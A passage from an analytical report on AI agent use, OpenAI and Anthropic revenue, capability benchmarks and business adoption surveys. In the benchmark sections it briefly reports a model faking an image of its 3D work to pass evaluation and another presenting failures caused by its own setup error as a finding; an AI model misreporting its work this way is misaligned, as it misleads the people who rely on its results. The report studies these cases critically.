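The two kinds of software work together made up only about 16% of sessions. The largest category includes combining updates into one report, reconciling spreadsheets and writing checklists for new employees. Anthropic calls this "the work around the work" because many jobs involve it but few people consider it their main responsibility. The category is large partly because the list has no separate entries for marketing, finance or human resources.

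OpenAI's data on Codex is the best evidence of how quickly agents spread. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex's weekly users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026, with the fastest growth among people who weren't developers. The researchers, most of whom work for OpenAI, classified people by their recent requests. They checked the labels against the job titles of some OpenAI employees, and more than 90% of engineers and sales staff were placed in the expected group.

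The growth figures for Codex have two weaknesses. Users were classified by what they did in the 30 days before June 11, so someone who began as a programmer and later moved on to writing memos counts as a non-developer even for the time they spent programming. OpenAI also released Mac and Windows versions of Codex, opened it to users of its cheapest plans and updated it for office work during the period. These changes could have brought in many non-developers even if the model had stayed the same.

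Codex use was still far from universal outside OpenAI. The table shows how many users of either product used Codex in the 28 days to June 11, 2026, and how much of the two products' generated text came from Codex.

| Type of account | Users who used Codex | Output tokens from Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Business | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI employees | nearly all | 99.8% |

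The average individual Codex user generated at least 20 times as many tokens with Codex as the average individual generated with ChatGPT, so a small number of people can account for much of the usage. Anthropic's revenue shows the same pattern of heavy use by relatively few people. Long agent sessions also contain text that customers don't want for its own sake, so Codex users don't necessarily get 20 times as much useful work.

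People also gave Codex bigger jobs. Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. Codex didn't necessarily finish the work. The figures come from 0.1% of individual accounts, all belonging to users who let OpenAI train on their data.

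### How far to trust usage logs

Each usage log covers only one company's users, so it doesn't describe AI use as a whole. ChatGPT was popular with the general public and Claude with programmers, which helps explain why coding made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages but more than a third of Claude chats. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out that nearly all studies of this kind cover American platforms, so little is known about how people use Chinese ones.

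Models assign the labels, and they can make mistakes or start applying a new definition. A labeling change partway through a study could look like a real change in what people do. Anthropic began its Cowork sample on May 11 because the shares of different kinds of work had shifted around that date. It thinks a change in its labeling system likely caused the shift.

Anthropic collected at most a fixed number of Cowork sessions per hour, and the 1.2 million sessions average about 2,400 an hour. If people started 100,000 sessions at 11 a.m. and 5,000 at 3 a.m., both hours could contribute the same number to the sample. The shares therefore give too much weight to quiet hours, and the data can't show how much people used Cowork or how quickly use was growing.

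Codex's measured share of usage also depends on how it is averaged. Codex generated 17.6% of all output tokens for legal staff at OpenAI's business customers, but only 1.9% of the average legal employee's. If nine lawyers generate 1,000 tokens each in ChatGPT and a tenth generates 5,000 in Codex, Codex's share of all tokens is 36%, but the average lawyer's share is 10%. The share of all tokens is more relevant to revenue from usage, and the average person's share is more relevant to how many people have changed the way they work.

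Most importantly, the number of sessions doesn't show how much work was finished. A manager might need five sessions to produce one forecast, or throw away the result of the first. For Claude Code, Anthropic looks for hard evidence of success, such as passing tests or saved code. It found this in about 30% of sessions by people in software jobs and 26% of sessions by others. A model using a looser standard rated nearly 90% of each group's code-producing sessions at least partly successful. A session without hard evidence may still have succeeded, but the gap between the two measures is large. Anthropic published no success rate for Cowork.

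Heavy use also doesn't show that a task is important. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes 207,049 sessions of research work, in which data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions. Scientists surveyed for the study thought coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results than data analysis did.

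### When agents spread beyond programming

OpenAI's own employees provide the strongest evidence that early 2025 was not the turning point. They had unlimited access to its AI tools, and their employer was promoting agents. Yet in January 2026, a year after Operator's launch, legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex. Codex generated about 20% of their output tokens by early April and about 75% within another month. OpenAI was training its staff to use Codex at the time, so other companies probably moved more slowly.

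This comparison may miss some earlier use of agents, because Johnston and colleagues counted all ChatGPT use as conversation, including agent mode and deep research. But agents were probably a minor part of ChatGPT use in 2025, since even in June 2026 ChatGPT used an outside tool such as a browser in only 22% of its turns, compared with 60% for Codex.

The Claude data fits the same timeline. In October 2025, about 10% of Claude Code sessions were for writing or data analysis, so some people were already using agents for office work, though with a tool designed for programmers. That share doubled over the next six months. The jump in whole-task requests between January and August 2025 is the best evidence for an earlier boom, but it had partly reversed by November and includes coding as well as office work.

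The early launches mattered because Operator and deep research became parts of ChatGPT and let people try agents. But many office workers began using office agents only after the year in which companies introduced them, though the common account places both in the same year. Office agents therefore probably contributed little to the $23.5 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic added to their combined run rate in 2025. Deep research may have persuaded some people to buy ChatGPT subscriptions, but OpenAI hasn't published data showing how many.

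### Revenue from office agents

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a revenue figure for an agent aimed mainly at work other than programming. Both include such agents in their general subscriptions, as OpenAI also does with its programming agent, Codex.

The clearest figure is Sacra's estimate, cited in Asplund's *Manus at $90M/year*, that Manus reached $90 million in annualized revenue by August 2025, five months after launch. That was fast growth for a new company, but the revenue was only about 0.5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run rate at the time, and less than a fifth of Claude Code's. The figure is an outside estimate, and some of the revenue came from people who used Manus to build websites.

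Writing and data analysis made up between 10% and 20% of Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. If they accounted for the same share of Claude Code's $2.5 billion revenue run rate in February 2026, this office work brought in roughly $250 million to $500 million a year, or 2 to 4% of Anthropic's total run rate. The real figure could be well outside that range, because sessions vary greatly in cost and programmers also write documents and analyze data.

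Cowork would need millions of users to rival coding as a source of revenue. Even at $75 a month each, which is more than the average for business users who don't write code, 5.2 million users would supply only 10% of Anthropic's $47 billion run rate in May 2026.

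## Tests of agent capability set against revenue

Coding agents brought in far more money than office agents did, and it is tempting to explain this by what each kind could do. The reasoning from revenue to capability usually runs as follows:

1. Customers pay for agents because they want useful work done.
2. Customers who keep paying have found the work useful.
3. If revenue grows faster, agents must be getting more capable.

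Customers mostly pay for useful work. Pointless token use and attempts to copy a model bring in some revenue, but probably not most of it. A bigger problem with using revenue as evidence of agent capability is that much of it, including the revenue from many ChatGPT subscriptions, doesn't come from agents.

Repeat payment is better evidence of agent capability than a first purchase, especially when customers pay by the token and can stop at any time. It shows that customers believe the work is worth at least its price. They can be wrong, as were the volunteers who praised Operator and Manus even when the agents had failed. And if a task costs $4 in tokens, the result only has to be worth $4 to the customer, who may still have done most of the job by hand.

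The inference from faster revenue growth to greater agent capability is the weakest step in the argument, because revenue also depends on prices and the number of customers. To measure capability separately, testers have to give successive models the same tasks.

### Time horizons on software tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks first, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The model then tries each task six times. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR fits a curve to them, which can be written as:

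chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *k* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average, and the odds vary from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

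METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The table also includes figures for Claude Opus 4.5, from AXRP's podcast interview with a METR researcher, *47* (2026), and for Opus 4.6, from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Release or measurement | Time horizon |
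|---|---|---|
| Best public model | March 2025 | about 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (95% interval: 5.3 to 66) |
| Best public model | November 2026, on newer and harder tasks | up to 27 hours |

The first and last rows alone imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months, so the exact pace depends on which models and tasks METR includes. The length of the horizon is less certain than its growth rate. METR's older tasks became too easy for the best models, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours on them were unreliable. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modeling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%,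 but a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

These tasks are also better defined than most paid work, with full instructions and a clear test of success. The contractors start with no more background than the model has, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours.

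The November update included some tasks that call for judgment, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

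Horizons on real work may be much shorter than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. Naam used the horizon at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is shorter than the usual one. The benchmark-based estimate for the best models was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out to about 12 minutes. Naam got the 26.7 hours by converting scores from another index to METR's scale, so it is not a direct measurement. Some real requests may also be impossible to complete, which would make the internal horizons look too short. Even if 12 minutes is several times too low, the comparison suggests that customers can spend heavily on agents that are reliable only on fairly short tasks.

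### Why a similar pace does not establish cause

OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate doubled every 5.4 months in 2025 and every 4.7 months in the first ten months of 2026, not much slower than METR's time horizons. In 2025, Anthropic's run rate doubled about every 3.8 months, almost exactly METR's pace, and OpenAI's doubled about every 6.4 months. Both companies had models near the frontier, so differences in capability are unlikely to explain much of the difference in growth.

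Any two quantities that grow exponentially will rise together, whether or not one causes the other. Revenue and capability also share a cause, since developers use additional computing power to train better models and to serve more customers. And revenue can increase capability, because revenue and the investment it attracts help pay for the next model.

Time horizons are also harder to interpret than revenue, because doubling a horizon doesn't necessarily represent the same improvement in capability at every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5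 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Comparing when the two series sped up and slowed down is more informative. They may have sped up together in early 2026, when Anthropic's sales accelerated after Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had more than twice its predecessor's measured horizon. However, the size of that improvement is very uncertain, because the interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5. After August the series appear to have diverged. Combined revenue growth slowed to a doubling time of eight or nine months, while METR was still reporting rapid improvement in November.

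The sharp rise in day-long jobs given to Codex in early 2026 is some direct evidence that capability increases revenue. People requested bigger jobs as models became able to do longer tasks, and longer jobs bring in more revenue when customers pay by the token. Better software and greater familiarity with agents could also have encouraged bigger requests, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from capability.

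### Professional and spreadsheet work

Much of the recent acceleration in AI capability may not extend to office work. Epoch AI found the acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in those fields are easy to check automatically, so developers can train models by rewarding correct results.

OpenAI's test of professional work, GDPval, covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Each task is to produce a piece of professional work, such as a document or spreadsheet, and experts compare the model's version with a professional's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI released the test in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons.

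Newer models score much higher on the public tasks. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data written by experts, lists 2026 scores for those tasks and for an extended version that it keeps private.

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's private version |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

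Fable 5 has the lowest score on the public tasks and the highest on the private ones. A likely explanation is that some developers tuned their models to the public tasks or very similar ones. If the private tasks were only harder, the models would probably have stayed in roughly the same order. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are no longer reliable, and its scores may not be comparable with OpenAI's from 2025. Still, the private results are probably the better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work.

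The Remote Labor Index is a harder test, made up of 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and together the projects were worth more than $144,000. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a client would accept the agent's.

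In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six of the projects (2.5%). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, with results first published in July 2026, reports that Fable 5 passed about 38 (15.8%). Some of the increase came from a better setup. The testers gave the newer agents professional software and added a second agent that criticized each draft. They also let Fable 5 spend $150 per project, compared with $50 for other models.

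At that success rate, an agent is a poor replacement for a freelancer on a randomly chosen project. If every attempt reached the $150 limit, a client would spend about $950 for each acceptable result, while the freelancers' projects were worth about $600 on average. Actual costs would be lower because most attempts don't reach the limit, and a client could do much better by choosing only the kinds of project agents do well.

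METR's approach doesn't work on these projects, because agents were no less likely to succeed on the ones that took people longer. They could produce digital art quickly but couldn't transcribe music, which takes a skilled person little time. A 27-hour horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't predict how an agent will do on a 27-hour design project.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with a model. The automated judge put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from the human evaluators. The judge missed faults that an evaluator could find only by opening the files in professional software. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model. Automated scores for office work may also be inflated where nobody opens and checks the files.

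The best-known spreadsheet test is SpreadsheetBench, built from 912 questions from Excel forums. In September 2025, Microsoft reported that its Agent Mode in Excel answered 57.2% correctly, compared with 71.3% for people. Newer tests combine spreadsheets with other software. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include one in which agents use Google's office programs to do several hours' worth of work in investment banking, consulting or corporate law. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scores 75.5%, plus or minus 4.7 points.

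Agents have also become faster at operating ordinary software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. A customer might value the time saved more than the extra seven points.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and the Mercor test. They expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but they don't expect those scores to show that AI can take over whole jobs, because the benchmark tasks are too well defined and self-contained. In a real office, somebody first has to work out what the task is and collect the files.

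Revenue may also come from a narrower range of work than these tests cover. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come mostly from fields where the best models bring high returns. Their benchmark covers 11 such fields, including chip design, finance and software engineering, and leaves out government, insurance and real estate. The best model scored only 12% when they introduced the benchmark in November 2026. If their forecast is right, revenue can grow quickly while AI is still of little use in most occupations.

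### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on work that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with six models and 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements.

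A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model could take over 65% of the work, because the requirements it met may have been the easier ones and every result would have needed revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, which a reader who hadn't checked the setup could easily have believed.

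*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November. Again, none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, which makes it risky to let them check themselves.

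The lack of any passes partly reflects the choice of tasks. Hong and her co-authors had removed a basic chart-making task by October because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A list that drops tasks once models master them will always make models look unable to do the job. The sample is also very small and comes from one research organization, whose work depends more on judgment than many office jobs do.

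In contrast to the previous test, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. OpenAI's run rate was reportedly flat in October and November, so having the top model on a broad test evidently didn't guarantee growth. The model's weakness in programming could explain this, since customers have spent heavily on programming agents. A few weeks of sales are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that revenue follows capability in particular kinds of work rather than general capability.

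### Why a model that fails can be worth buying

A customer has reason to pay for a model if it lets an employee do a task more cheaply, even if the model doesn't meet Epoch's standard of being able to replace the employee on that task.

Suppose an analyst who costs $60 an hour needs five hours to write a market report. An agent drafts one for $4. None of its drafts is good enough to send, so it fails the professional standard every time. But 70% are usable, meaning that the analyst can fix them in an hour and a half. The other 30% are useless, and the analyst has to write the report from scratch. Instructing the agent and checking the draft takes an hour in every case. The average time saved per report is:

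share of usable drafts × (time by hand − time to fix) − time to instruct and check

This comes to 0.7 × (5 − 1.5) − 1 = 1.45 hours, worth $87. After paying for the agent, the company saves $83 per report.

| Usable drafts | Time to instruct and check | Time saved | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1 hour | 14 minutes | about $10 |
| 70% | 1 hour | 1 hour 27 minutes | $83 |
| 70% | 15 minutes | 2 hours 12 minutes | $128 |
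| 70% | 2 hours 30 minutes | −3 minutes | −$7 |

The numbers are invented, but the same success rate can be valuable in one field and worthless in another because checking times differ. The agent saves money when checking takes 15 minutes, as it might for code with good automated tests, but loses money when an analyst has to spend two and a half hours tracing every formula in a spreadsheet. Agents could therefore have sold first to programmers even if they had been equally good at office work.

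Doubling the share of usable drafts from 35% to 70% makes the agent more than eight times as valuable to the company, but the developer earns $4 per report either way. The improvement would raise the developer's revenue only if the company ordered more reports or other companies started buying.

The calculation also assumes that the analyst finds every mistake. Suppose one report in 20 goes out with a serious error that the analyst wouldn't have made alone, and each such error costs the company $2,000. The average loss is $100 per report, more than the $83 saved. The company might keep paying for the AI for years without noticing the loss.

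The cost of failure also affects which model customers choose. Signal65, an analyst firm, calculated that $100 buys 41 correct tasks from Fable 5.1 and 1,295 from the small model Qwen3.8-27B, so each correct result from Fable costs about 30 times as much. A company can reasonably pay the difference where a mistake is expensive and hard to find. For sorting routine email, it would probably choose the cheaper model, and the developer of the more capable one would earn nothing from that work.

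## Surveys and payment records of AI adoption

A developer's revenue can grow quickly while the number of firms using AI hardly changes. Researchers measure adoption by asking firms and workers whether they use AI, or by checking whether companies pay for it. Around the end of 2025, US figures ranged from 18% to 78% because each method counted something different.

### Official business surveys

The US Census Bureau runs its Business Trends and Outlook Survey every two weeks, asking a sample of employers outside farming about their recent activity. In September 2023, it added a question on whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services." The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US research organization, reports that the share of firms answering yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025.

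Most of that rise came in the second half of the period. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, the writer Dror Poleg fitted two straight lines to the data and found that adoption grew by 1.2 percentage points a year until about August 2024 and by 4.4 points a year after that. Poleg chose the date that fitted the data best, so it may not mark a real turning point.

In November 2025, the Census Bureau changed its survey question about AI use, replacing "producing goods or services" with "any of its business functions." Under the old wording, a firm that used AI only to write advertisements or sort invoices could truthfully answer no. Ramp, which sells corporate payment cards, points out in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that the old question also confused software companies, which don't make goods in the way a factory does. In the first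 results with the new wording, 17.3% of firms reported using AI.

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* treats the change in the survey question as a natural experiment, because firms' behavior had little time to change. A rough calculation separates the effect of the wording from real growth. The old series ended on October 5, six weeks before the change. At 4.4 percentage points a year, real growth over six weeks would have added about half a point. The other 6.8 points of the increase came from the wording, so about two-fifths of the firms that now reported using AI would have answered no to the old question. Anyone who joined the two series would see business adoption jump by 70% in the autumn of 2025, just before Anthropic's revenue growth accelerated, and might wrongly connect the jump to that growth.

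Growth since then has been modest. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and between 20% and 23% expected to use it within six months. Use increased among firms with at least 20 employees but not significantly among smaller ones. In the spring, 32% of firms with 100 to 249 employees and 37% of firms with 250 or more used AI.

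Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* reports that about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI in August 2026. Since most US employers are very small, the share of all US employers using AI was probably only a little above 20%.

Europe's official figures are similar. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asks firms each year whether they use any of several AI technologies, including speech recognition, image recognition and software that generates text. The share using at least one rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. Eurostat surveys only firms with at least 10 employees, which raises its figure compared with the American one. Its list also includes technologies much older than ChatGPT, so some of these firms may not use generative AI.

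### A repeated survey of workers

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans about generative AI every quarter since August 2024, using a nationally representative online survey of adults aged 18 to 64. According to their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, people with jobs answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and a second one about use outside work. Anyone who answers yes to either counts as a user, whether the tool is free or paid.

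Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, found that 45% of adults in this age group used generative AI in late 2024. Among people with jobs, 27% had used it for work in the previous week, but only 10% had used it every workday. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, found that overall use had risen 10 percentage points in 12 months, to 54.6%.

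Use at work has grown more slowly than AI companies' revenue. Poleg, who also tracks this survey, reports that in the second quarter of 2026 nearly four in ten employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, up from about three in ten in late 2024. The survey's broader measure, which doesn't require use in the past week, was already about 41% in November 2025. The two measures aren't comparable, so they don't show a decline in 2026.

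### Company payments recorded by Ramp

Survey answers depend on what people remember and what they think counts as AI. Ramp avoids this problem by looking at what its customers buy. Its AI Index counts their corporate card and invoice payments, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. A company counts as one adopter whether it pays $20 or $2 million for AI. The data covers more than 50,000 US businesses, according to *Latest Ramp AI Index*, a post on a forum for investment professionals.

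*The Year AI Went Industrial*, a summary of an annual report on the AI industry, puts the share of companies paying for AI at 5% in 2023 and 44% in 2025. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) gives 44.8% for October 2025, and Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reports almost no change in November. The share then rose to 46.8% in January 2026 and 50.6% in April. Growth had slowed again by August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, which also raises the concern that businesses were turning to cheaper models.

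The share of businesses paying individual AI developers changed far more than the share paying for AI overall. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reports that 19.5% of businesses paid Anthropic in January. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* reports that this share had reached 34.4% by April, compared with 32.3% for OpenAI.

Most of Anthropic's new customers on Ramp must already have been paying for AI, because Anthropic's share rose by 14.9 points between January and April while the share of businesses paying any AI company rose by only 3.8. Many also kept their old supplier. The April shares of Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 66.7%, but only 50.6% of businesses paid for AI, so at least 16% paid both companies. A developer can therefore gain thousands of customers in a few months without many more firms adopting AI.

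### Why the estimates differ

A Federal Reserve staff note (2026) compares the Census and worker surveys with a third, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of business executives. The table lists the note's figures for the executives' survey and for workers in November 2025, as reported by the technology news site TechInformed, alongside the other measures.

| Source | What it counts | Late 2025 | 2026 |
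|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms using AI in any business function | about 18% | 17 to 20% (to May) |
| Bick and colleagues | Workers using generative AI for their jobs | 41% | nearly 40% in the past week (second quarter) |
| Atlanta Fed | Share of the labor force at firms that have adopted AI | 78% | |
| Ramp | Ramp's business customers paying for AI | 45% | 50.6% (April) |

The Census figure counts every firm equally, while the Atlanta figure gives more weight to large employers. Suppose an economy has nine firms with 10 employees each and one with 910. Only the large firm uses AI, and 300 of its employees use it. Then 10% of firms use AI, 30% of workers use it, and 91% of workers are employed by a firm that uses it.

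But weighting can't explain the whole gap. Even among firms with at least 250 employees, only 37% told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Unless the very largest employers in that group are far ahead of the rest, weighting the Census answers by employment would give a figure below 40%, about half the Atlanta estimate. That would also be slightly below the share of workers who say they use AI for their jobs, even though a firm could in principle count as a user if just one of its workers used AI.

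The rest of the gap probably comes from who answers the surveys and what they count as use. The Federal Reserve note mentions differences in what respondents know and how much use they consider worth reporting, as well as a possible wish to give the answer that sounds best. An employee who has ChatGPT shorten an email counts as a user in the worker survey, but the manager who fills in the Census form may not know about it or may not count it as the company using AI. Conversely, an executive may know about a company-wide contract that many employees ignore.

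The share of firms paying for AI in Ramp's data is about two and a half times the share the Census Bureau found using it. The paying share should be lower, because some firms use only free tools. Ramp's figure is probably higher because its customers are mostly US companies that chose a fairly new financial software provider and are quicker to buy AI as well. Ramp's index is therefore more useful for measuring changes over time than the level of adoption in the whole economy. It may also miss some AI that firms buy as part of a larger software or cloud bill.

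### How much growth came from new customers

Since revenue is the number of paying customers times the average amount each pays, the growth rates multiply in the same way:

revenue growth = growth in customers × growth in spending per customer

According to Anthropic's filing, the number of customers that brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months rose about 12.5-fold, from over 950 in September 2025 to over 11,900 a year later. Revenue over the same 12-month periods grew 12.9-fold. On their own, these figures could suggest that nearly all of the growth came from new customers rather than higher spending.

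The number of customers spending more than $100,000 a year can rise without any new customers, because existing customers can start spending more. For example, a developer might have 100 customers, of which 10 spend $150,000 a year and 90 spend $20,000. If they all start spending nine times as much, the smaller ones will spend $180,000 each, and the number of large customers will rise from 10 to 100.

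Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900% suggests that this happened on a large scale. With a ninefold increase, a customer that had been spending about $11,000 a year would reach $100,000. The retention figure also gives a rough split of the company's revenue growth:

| | 12 months to September 2025 | 12 months to September 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing customers | $2.7 billion | $24.7 billion | $21.9 billion |
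| New customers | | $10.6 billion | $10.6 billion |
| Total | $2.7 billion | $35.3 billion | $32.5 billion |

On this estimate, about two-thirds of the increase came from customers Anthropic already had. This assumes that the 900% retention figure applies to all customers, but companies often calculate retention for business customers only. If the figure covered only customers that supplied 74% of revenue, their extra spending would explain about half of the increase.

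Franzen reports that more than 1,900 customers each generated at least $1 million in revenue over the year, including about 250 that generated at least $10 million. About 10,000 others generated between $100,000 and $1 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, notes that the count includes "prosumers," individuals who use the product professionally, as well as organizations.

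According to Patience, the number of businesses spending at an annual rate of more than $1 million doubled from 500 in February 2026 to over 1,000 by early April. Anthropic's run rate also roughly doubled in those weeks. The filing's count of 1,900 customers is stricter, since a business that started spending $300,000 a month in August would not yet have reached $1 million in September, even though its annual rate would be above that.

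Anthropic's smaller customers spent an average of about $230 over the year, slightly less than the price of 12 months of its $20 monthly subscription. Some of them are businesses that spend tens of thousands of dollars and raise the average, so a typical individual probably paid for only part of the year.

The next table gives a second estimate that doesn't depend on Anthropic's definition of retention. It uses the share of businesses in Ramp's data that paid Anthropic to estimate growth in Anthropic's number of customers. The last row uses a run rate of $68 billion for the end of August, halfway between the July and September figures.

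| Period | Ramp businesses paying Anthropic | Growth in customers | Growth in run rate | Growth in spending per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 4% to 16.7% | 4.2-fold | 9-fold | 2.2-fold |
| January to March 2026 | 16.7% to 30.6% | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| April to August 2026 | 30.6% to 43.8% | 1.4-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.6-fold |

During 2025, Anthropic's customer numbers grew faster than spending per customer. In early 2026 the two contributed about equally to revenue growth, and then spending per customer contributed slightly more. These comparisons are approximate because Anthropic sells worldwide and to individuals, while Ramp's data cover mostly American businesses.

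The two estimates are compatible. Ramp's figures imply that Anthropic had about 3.6 times as many business customers in August 2026 as in September 2025. If the old customers spent nine times as much as before, the new ones must each have spent much less, as one would expect of firms that had just started.

The share of Ramp's customers that paid OpenAI rose by only 0.3 percentage points in the year to April 2026, yet OpenAI's revenue run rate more than doubled between July 2025 and March 2026. Nearly all of that increase must have come from individual subscribers, firms outside Ramp's data or higher spending by existing customers.

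In the worker survey, the share of American adults using generative AI rose about 1.2-fold in the year to mid-2025, while the two developers' combined revenue grew 4.7-fold during 2025. On this very rough comparison, revenue per user would have risen almost fourfold. Some of that increase came from people who moved from free to paid versions, and some from users in other countries, whom the survey doesn't cover. Even so, the number of Americans trying AI for the first time was far too small to explain the revenue growth.

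### Comparison with personal computers and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming compare adoption of personal computers, the internet and generative AI the same number of years after each technology's first mass-market product. They count from the IBM PC in 1981, the internet's opening to commercial traffic in 1995, and ChatGPT's release in November 2022. After about three years, roughly 20% of adults used a personal computer and 30% used the internet, while they estimate that 54.6% used generative AI.

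In late 2024, Bick and colleagues found that generative AI had spread through workplaces about as fast as the personal computer had. Much of its unusually fast overall adoption therefore came from personal use.

The starting dates also affect the result. Hobbyists could buy personal computers in the 1970s, and universities used the internet long before 1995, so earlier starting dates would make the adoption of both technologies look slower. Language models also existed before ChatGPT, but few people outside the industry used them.

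A more serious difficulty is that the three technologies required very different commitments. An IBM PC cost more than $1,500 in 1981 and buyers had to learn how to operate it, whereas people could try ChatGPT by opening a website on a device they already owned. Rapid adoption shows that ChatGPT was easy to try and that many people found some use for it, but someone who asks it one question a week is far less committed than a family that bought a computer.

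### The dispute over how fast AI is spreading

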